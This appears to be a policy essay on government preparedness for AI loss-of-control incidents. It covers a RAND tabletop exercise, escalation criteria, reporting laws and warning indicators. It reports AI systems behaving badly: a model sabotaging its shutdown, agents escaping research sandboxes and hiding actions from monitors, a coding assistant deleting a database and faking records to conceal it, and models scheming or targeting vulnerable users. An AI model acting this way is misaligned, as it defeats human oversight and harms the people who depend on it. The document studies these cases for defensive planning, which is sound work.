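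In the first turn, a cyber attack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through equipment worldwide and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

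All four groups spent part of the first turn arguing about who was to blame, because the answer changed nearly everything else.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | Relations with China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
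| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

The players considered these responses incompatible. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it to help shut down networks around the world. They also said that fear of further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action, which makes an early mistake about the attacker more dangerous.

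Having a leading suspect is not enough to justify mobilising. Suppose the attacker is either China or a rogue AI, and that mobilising against China would do 100 units of harm if the AI was responsible, while seeking China's help would do 40 if China was responsible. Mobilising is then the better choice only if the probability that China did it is above 100 ÷ 140, or about 71%.

The real incidents of 2026 show how much attribution depends on developers' records. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In another case, AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, recognised tactics that OpenAI's agents had used at about the same time, but would not confidently attribute the attempts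 to OpenAI. An agent running on stolen computers might have no developer with records to search.

The players therefore looked for actions that would suit every attacker:

- strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military command and communications;
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised;
- planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

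They called these "no-regret" responses because they would make sense whoever was responsible, but isolating a data centre can still hurt the people who depend on it. A government can safely prepare now by finding out who those people are and how to serve them from somewhere else.

In every run, the players wanted to shut down particular machines but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. The government would also need help from foreign manufacturers, which might have made many of the robots. Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment the country needed. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone networks that officials would use to coordinate the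 response.

Four runs can show what informed people would worry about, but not which response would work. The agents followed a script, so they did not adapt to the players' plans. The script also revealed the attacker after a week, so the runs did not test whether officials could have identified it themselves. Two-thirds of the players were analysts, and RAND staff decided which of the players' concerns mattered most. The scenario does not specify that the agents are superintelligent, so it is closer to the case of spreading agents than to the extreme case.

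Smith and colleagues may give future players a way to identify the attacker quickly, or better-protected infrastructure, to see how much each helps. A government that borrows the format should also have a team act as the AI and keep the attacker's identity uncertain until the end. It should make the players contact the people named in the plan using only the backup phones.

### Detecting, escalating and containing an incident

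Before senior officials can meet, somebody has to notice the incident and decide that it is serious enough to call them. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, find gaps at each stage:

- **Detection** relies on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with few independent checks. A model may behave differently in a test, and people can modify an openly released model where no developer can see.
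- **Escalation** has no agreed threshold. Companies' safety frameworks differ, and none of them clearly establishes when a loss of control becomes an emergency.
- **Containment** may fail if an AI gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices. Firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough.

They recommend a shared definition of loss of control, regular exercises at AI companies, whistleblower protection, and fast and flexible containment measures.

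OpenAI has since adopted a rule specific enough to rehearse. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes software that monitors a model's activity and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the monitored models' use of computing power.

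The best feature of this rule is that doubt leads to a pause. A utility could copy it by taking an AI agent offline whenever staff can't explain an alarm within half an hour. Waiting an hour may be too long, because in one of the 2026 incidents an agent's malicious software ran on 15 real systems in about that time.

Governments also need to decide when an incident concerns other countries. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria that lead to one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is necessary.

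Officials first ask whether AI helped to cause the incident and whether the law excludes the incident, as it often does for military uses. They then escalate immediately, whether or not anyone has been hurt, if an AI has helped someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if a model's weights have left the developer's systems, or if the developer has lost control of the model. International health rules similarly require a report after a single case of smallpox.

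For all other incidents, officials group the incident with earlier ones that had the same cause and judge their combined harm. They also consider whether the harm is spreading across borders and whether a near miss has exposed a weakness elsewhere. To judge whether the damage is irreversible, they ask whether people can contain the AI, regain control of it, restore the equipment and restore society. These four questions are particularly useful in the extreme case, because people might repair a power grid and still have no control over the AI that runs it.

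Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten real incidents, of which five led to "escalate", two to "alert" and three to "discard". The loss-of-control example, a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its work, led only to an alert. The criteria discarded a case of military targeting because it fell under a legal exemption, which is a serious gap for anyone planning around military systems. The team tested its own criteria on incidents it had chosen, before the attack on Hugging Face, which would presumably count as a loss of developer control and lead straight to "escalate".

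Gradual dependence on AI would probably never set off an alarm designed for sudden events. Gomez and colleagues face a similar problem with psychological harm from chatbots, which is ongoing and has no clear beginning. They suggest setting a normal level and responding when the harm rises unusually far above it. A grid regulator could likewise measure how long staff need to take over from an AI, and step in if a handover that normally took one hour began to take six.

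Once an incident begins, governments have to decide how far to go. Gruetzemacher compares his escalation steps with the ladders of Cold War nuclear strategy, which let each side show resolve while leaving room to back down. Such ladders work less well against an opponent that doesn't communicate. In the second turn of the RAND exercise, the players wanted to know what motivated the agents, partly so they could try to talk to them.

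### Who must report, and who can act

Developers usually see the first signs of trouble, and Gomez and colleagues argue that developers have the least reason to report those signs. The people who could judge the harm often can't see what caused it. This is a strong argument for compulsory reporting, but the main laws mostly require reports only after harm has happened.

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent that has quietly gained access to a power grid but has not yet disrupted it would not meet this part of the definition. California's SB 53 covers the removal of a model's weights only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The law's only trigger that doesn't require confirmed harm is a model using deception to get around its developer's controls. It is unclear whether this trigger would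 have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were mostly trying to fool a test scorer.

California gives developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Even 24 hours is much longer than the 30 minutes in OpenAI's rule.

These laws can also miss a pattern of small incidents. SB 53 refers to "a single incident", and the EU AI Act has no working method for combining related ones. EU rules do require banks to combine computer failures with the same cause. A similar rule for AI would matter because few of the known intrusions by OpenAI's agents would look like a national emergency on their own.

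China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, includes AI among the risks that officials should monitor, so they could presumably use the usual disaster-response system in an AI emergency. But the plan gives them no authority over a model running in an American data centre, and American officials could not order a Chinese company to switch off a model.

Officials may receive a report without having the power to act on it. Smith and colleagues note that the American government would also depend on the owners of affected networks for information about the AI's behaviour. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a federal law that would fill some of these gaps. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the law would require companies to disclose serious incidents publicly, place independent evaluators inside them and let a regulator ban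 the release of a model that is too dangerous. A ban on release would not stop a model from escaping during training, which is when several of the 2026 incidents happened.

### Which warning signs can people observe?

The Institute for Security and Technology has adapted a method from Cold War intelligence, in which analysts watched for signs of an attack, such as troop movements. It distinguishes an *indicator*, a behaviour to watch for, from an *indication*, which is evidence that the behaviour has occurred. The table gives its seven indicators of a loss of control. The last column is a judgement based on the evidence and does not come from the Institute.

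| Indicator | Meaning | How easily people can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, data or help beyond what the operators allow | Fairly easily, from network and permission records |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Fairly easily, if somebody tries to shut the system down |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing trained safety habits | With effort, by repeating the same tests |
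| Deception | Causing people to believe something false | Only where they have an independent record |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training | Only when conditions change |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people or weak supervision | With difficulty, since most users see nothing wrong |
| Scheming | Secretly pursuing a conflicting goal while appearing obedient | With great difficulty |

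Self-preservation is easy to test. When Palisade Research tried to shut down AI models mid-task, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 early attempts. Clearer instructions reduced the sabotage but did not eliminate it in every model.

A test for goal misgeneralisation has to change something that stayed the same in training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. When they moved the coin to the middle, the agent ignored it and kept going right. A utility could test a dispatching agent in a simulator by removing a power line that was always present in training.

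Manipulation is much easier to miss. One study found that even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, models learned to target them and behaved properly with everyone else. If a tester tries such a model on 50 randomly chosen users, there is a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that none of them is vulnerable. Scheming is even harder to detect because a model that recognises a test may behave well for that reason. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models acted covertly less often when they recognised that they were being evaluated.

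The Institute counts insecure code from AI programming assistants as goal misgeneralisation, citing a study that found flaws in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-generated files. This is weak evidence of a loss of control, because human programmers also write insecure code.

The Institute combines the indicators into warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, the behaviour appears only in research. Level 2 means isolated incidents in ordinary use or several research findings that agree, and level 3 means repeated patterns. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, concealment and measurable harm, and at level 5 people's attempts to regain control are failing. The Institute doesn't say which level applies today.

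A planner would struggle to apply these definitions. In 2025 a coding assistant deleted a company's live database, created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the deletion and falsely claimed that the data could not be restored. The Institute for Security and Technology sees deception, self-preservation and scheming in this case. Three indicators, concealment and real harm are all features of level 4, although people contained the incident quickly. The Institute's *Q&A* (2026) gives a better rule, that the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation.

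### Signals that stopped training in 2026

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward a model for good results, for its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold. The attack on Hugging Face prompted the pause, as did early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety rules. OpenAI said it slowed down because its safeguards had to stay ahead of the risks.

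The second pause followed an incident in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents succeeded by using flaws that nobody had known about. OpenAI made repairs and resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

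The public learned of the restart only on 23 October. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had described other weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified this. OpenAI had also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September over unauthorised behaviour. It had released Astra 6.2 by late November, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

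Anthropic delayed training its next model without an incident prompting it to. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said the company wanted better alignment and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company would extend the delay if it was still dissatisfied in January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

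Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that the company itself decides when it is ready to continue. Smaller experiments also went on during the delay. But the post also says the company probably did postpone something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk and Anthropic had mentioned a delay in its stock-market filing in October.

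In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) objects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable.

The pauses are modest evidence that companies will restrain themselves for weeks even when doing so sets them back. They don't show what a company would do if it had to stop for a year while a rival caught up. OpenAI staff had also seen warning signs in May, but a clear signal is of little use if nobody has decided how to respond. A government plan should specify what starts a pause and who outside the company must agree before it ends.

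### Signals that should change the plan

The Institute's indicators concern an AI's behaviour, so they would not show that a country's last manual grid operators had retired. A planner also needs signals about the infrastructure itself. The thresholds in this table are illustrative, and "weight" means the weight given to the extreme case.

| Signal | Weight | Source of data | Change to the plan |
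|---|---|---|---|
| AI triples the pace of a leading developer's progress | Raise | Outside evaluators such as METR | Expect superintelligence sooner; start building shut-offs instead of studying them |
| The best models barely improve for two years | Lower | Independent tests and developers' training results | Postpone equipment useful only in the extreme case |
| An agent gathers money or computing power for a purpose that outlasts its task | Raise | Incident reports and agents' activity records | Stop agents from changing settings in control systems |
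| Agents survive on stolen computers for a week after discovery | Raise | Cloud companies and national cyber agencies | Rehearse isolating data centres together with other countries |
| Outside experts try for a year to get agents past a developer's safeguards undetected, and fail | Lower | Published results from the outside experts | Move some money from prevention to ordinary backups |
| Staff need longer to take over from an AI than backup supplies last | Raise | Utilities' switch-off drills | Stop further delegation and retrain staff |
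| Robots repair power lines and servers without human help | Raise | Trials by utilities and manufacturers | Require physical shut-offs on robots |
| Crews restart a regional grid without AI in surprise drills | Lower | Regulators' reports | Buy fewer new shut-offs, but keep the crews and drills |

According to UNN, METR found in November that AI was helping Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, so the first threshold may be close. OpenAI has published figures on how well its models predict text after pretraining and has asked other companies to do the same. If those companies agree, officials will have an early sign of a slowdown or a sudden jump.

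Officials should not give this scenario less weight just because no incidents have been reported, since victims have often learned of an intrusion only when the developer told them. Officials should also write down the thresholds for changing the plan before they need them. Otherwise, a company can dismiss an incident as exceptional, or a finance ministry can use a quiet year to justify cutting the drills.

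A planner can work out roughly how far one signal should move an estimate. Suppose an agent gathers resources for a purpose beyond its task, and this is four times as likely if a future superintelligence's goals would conflict with oversight as if they wouldn't. The planner's odds of conflicting goals should then rise fourfold. With the earlier central estimates, the probability of conflicting goals would rise from 30% to 63%, and that of the extreme case from 1.8% to 3.8%.

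The central planner had already chosen prevention over backup systems, so the signal would change only how urgently they acted. The optimist started at 0.03%, and the same signal would raise that to about 0.09%, still below the 0.3% at which prevention became the better choice. Two signals of this strength, each about a different condition, would bring the optimist's estimate just short of 0.3%, and a third would take it above that threshold. If all three came from the same incident, their evidence would overlap, and the optimist should wait for more before moving the money.
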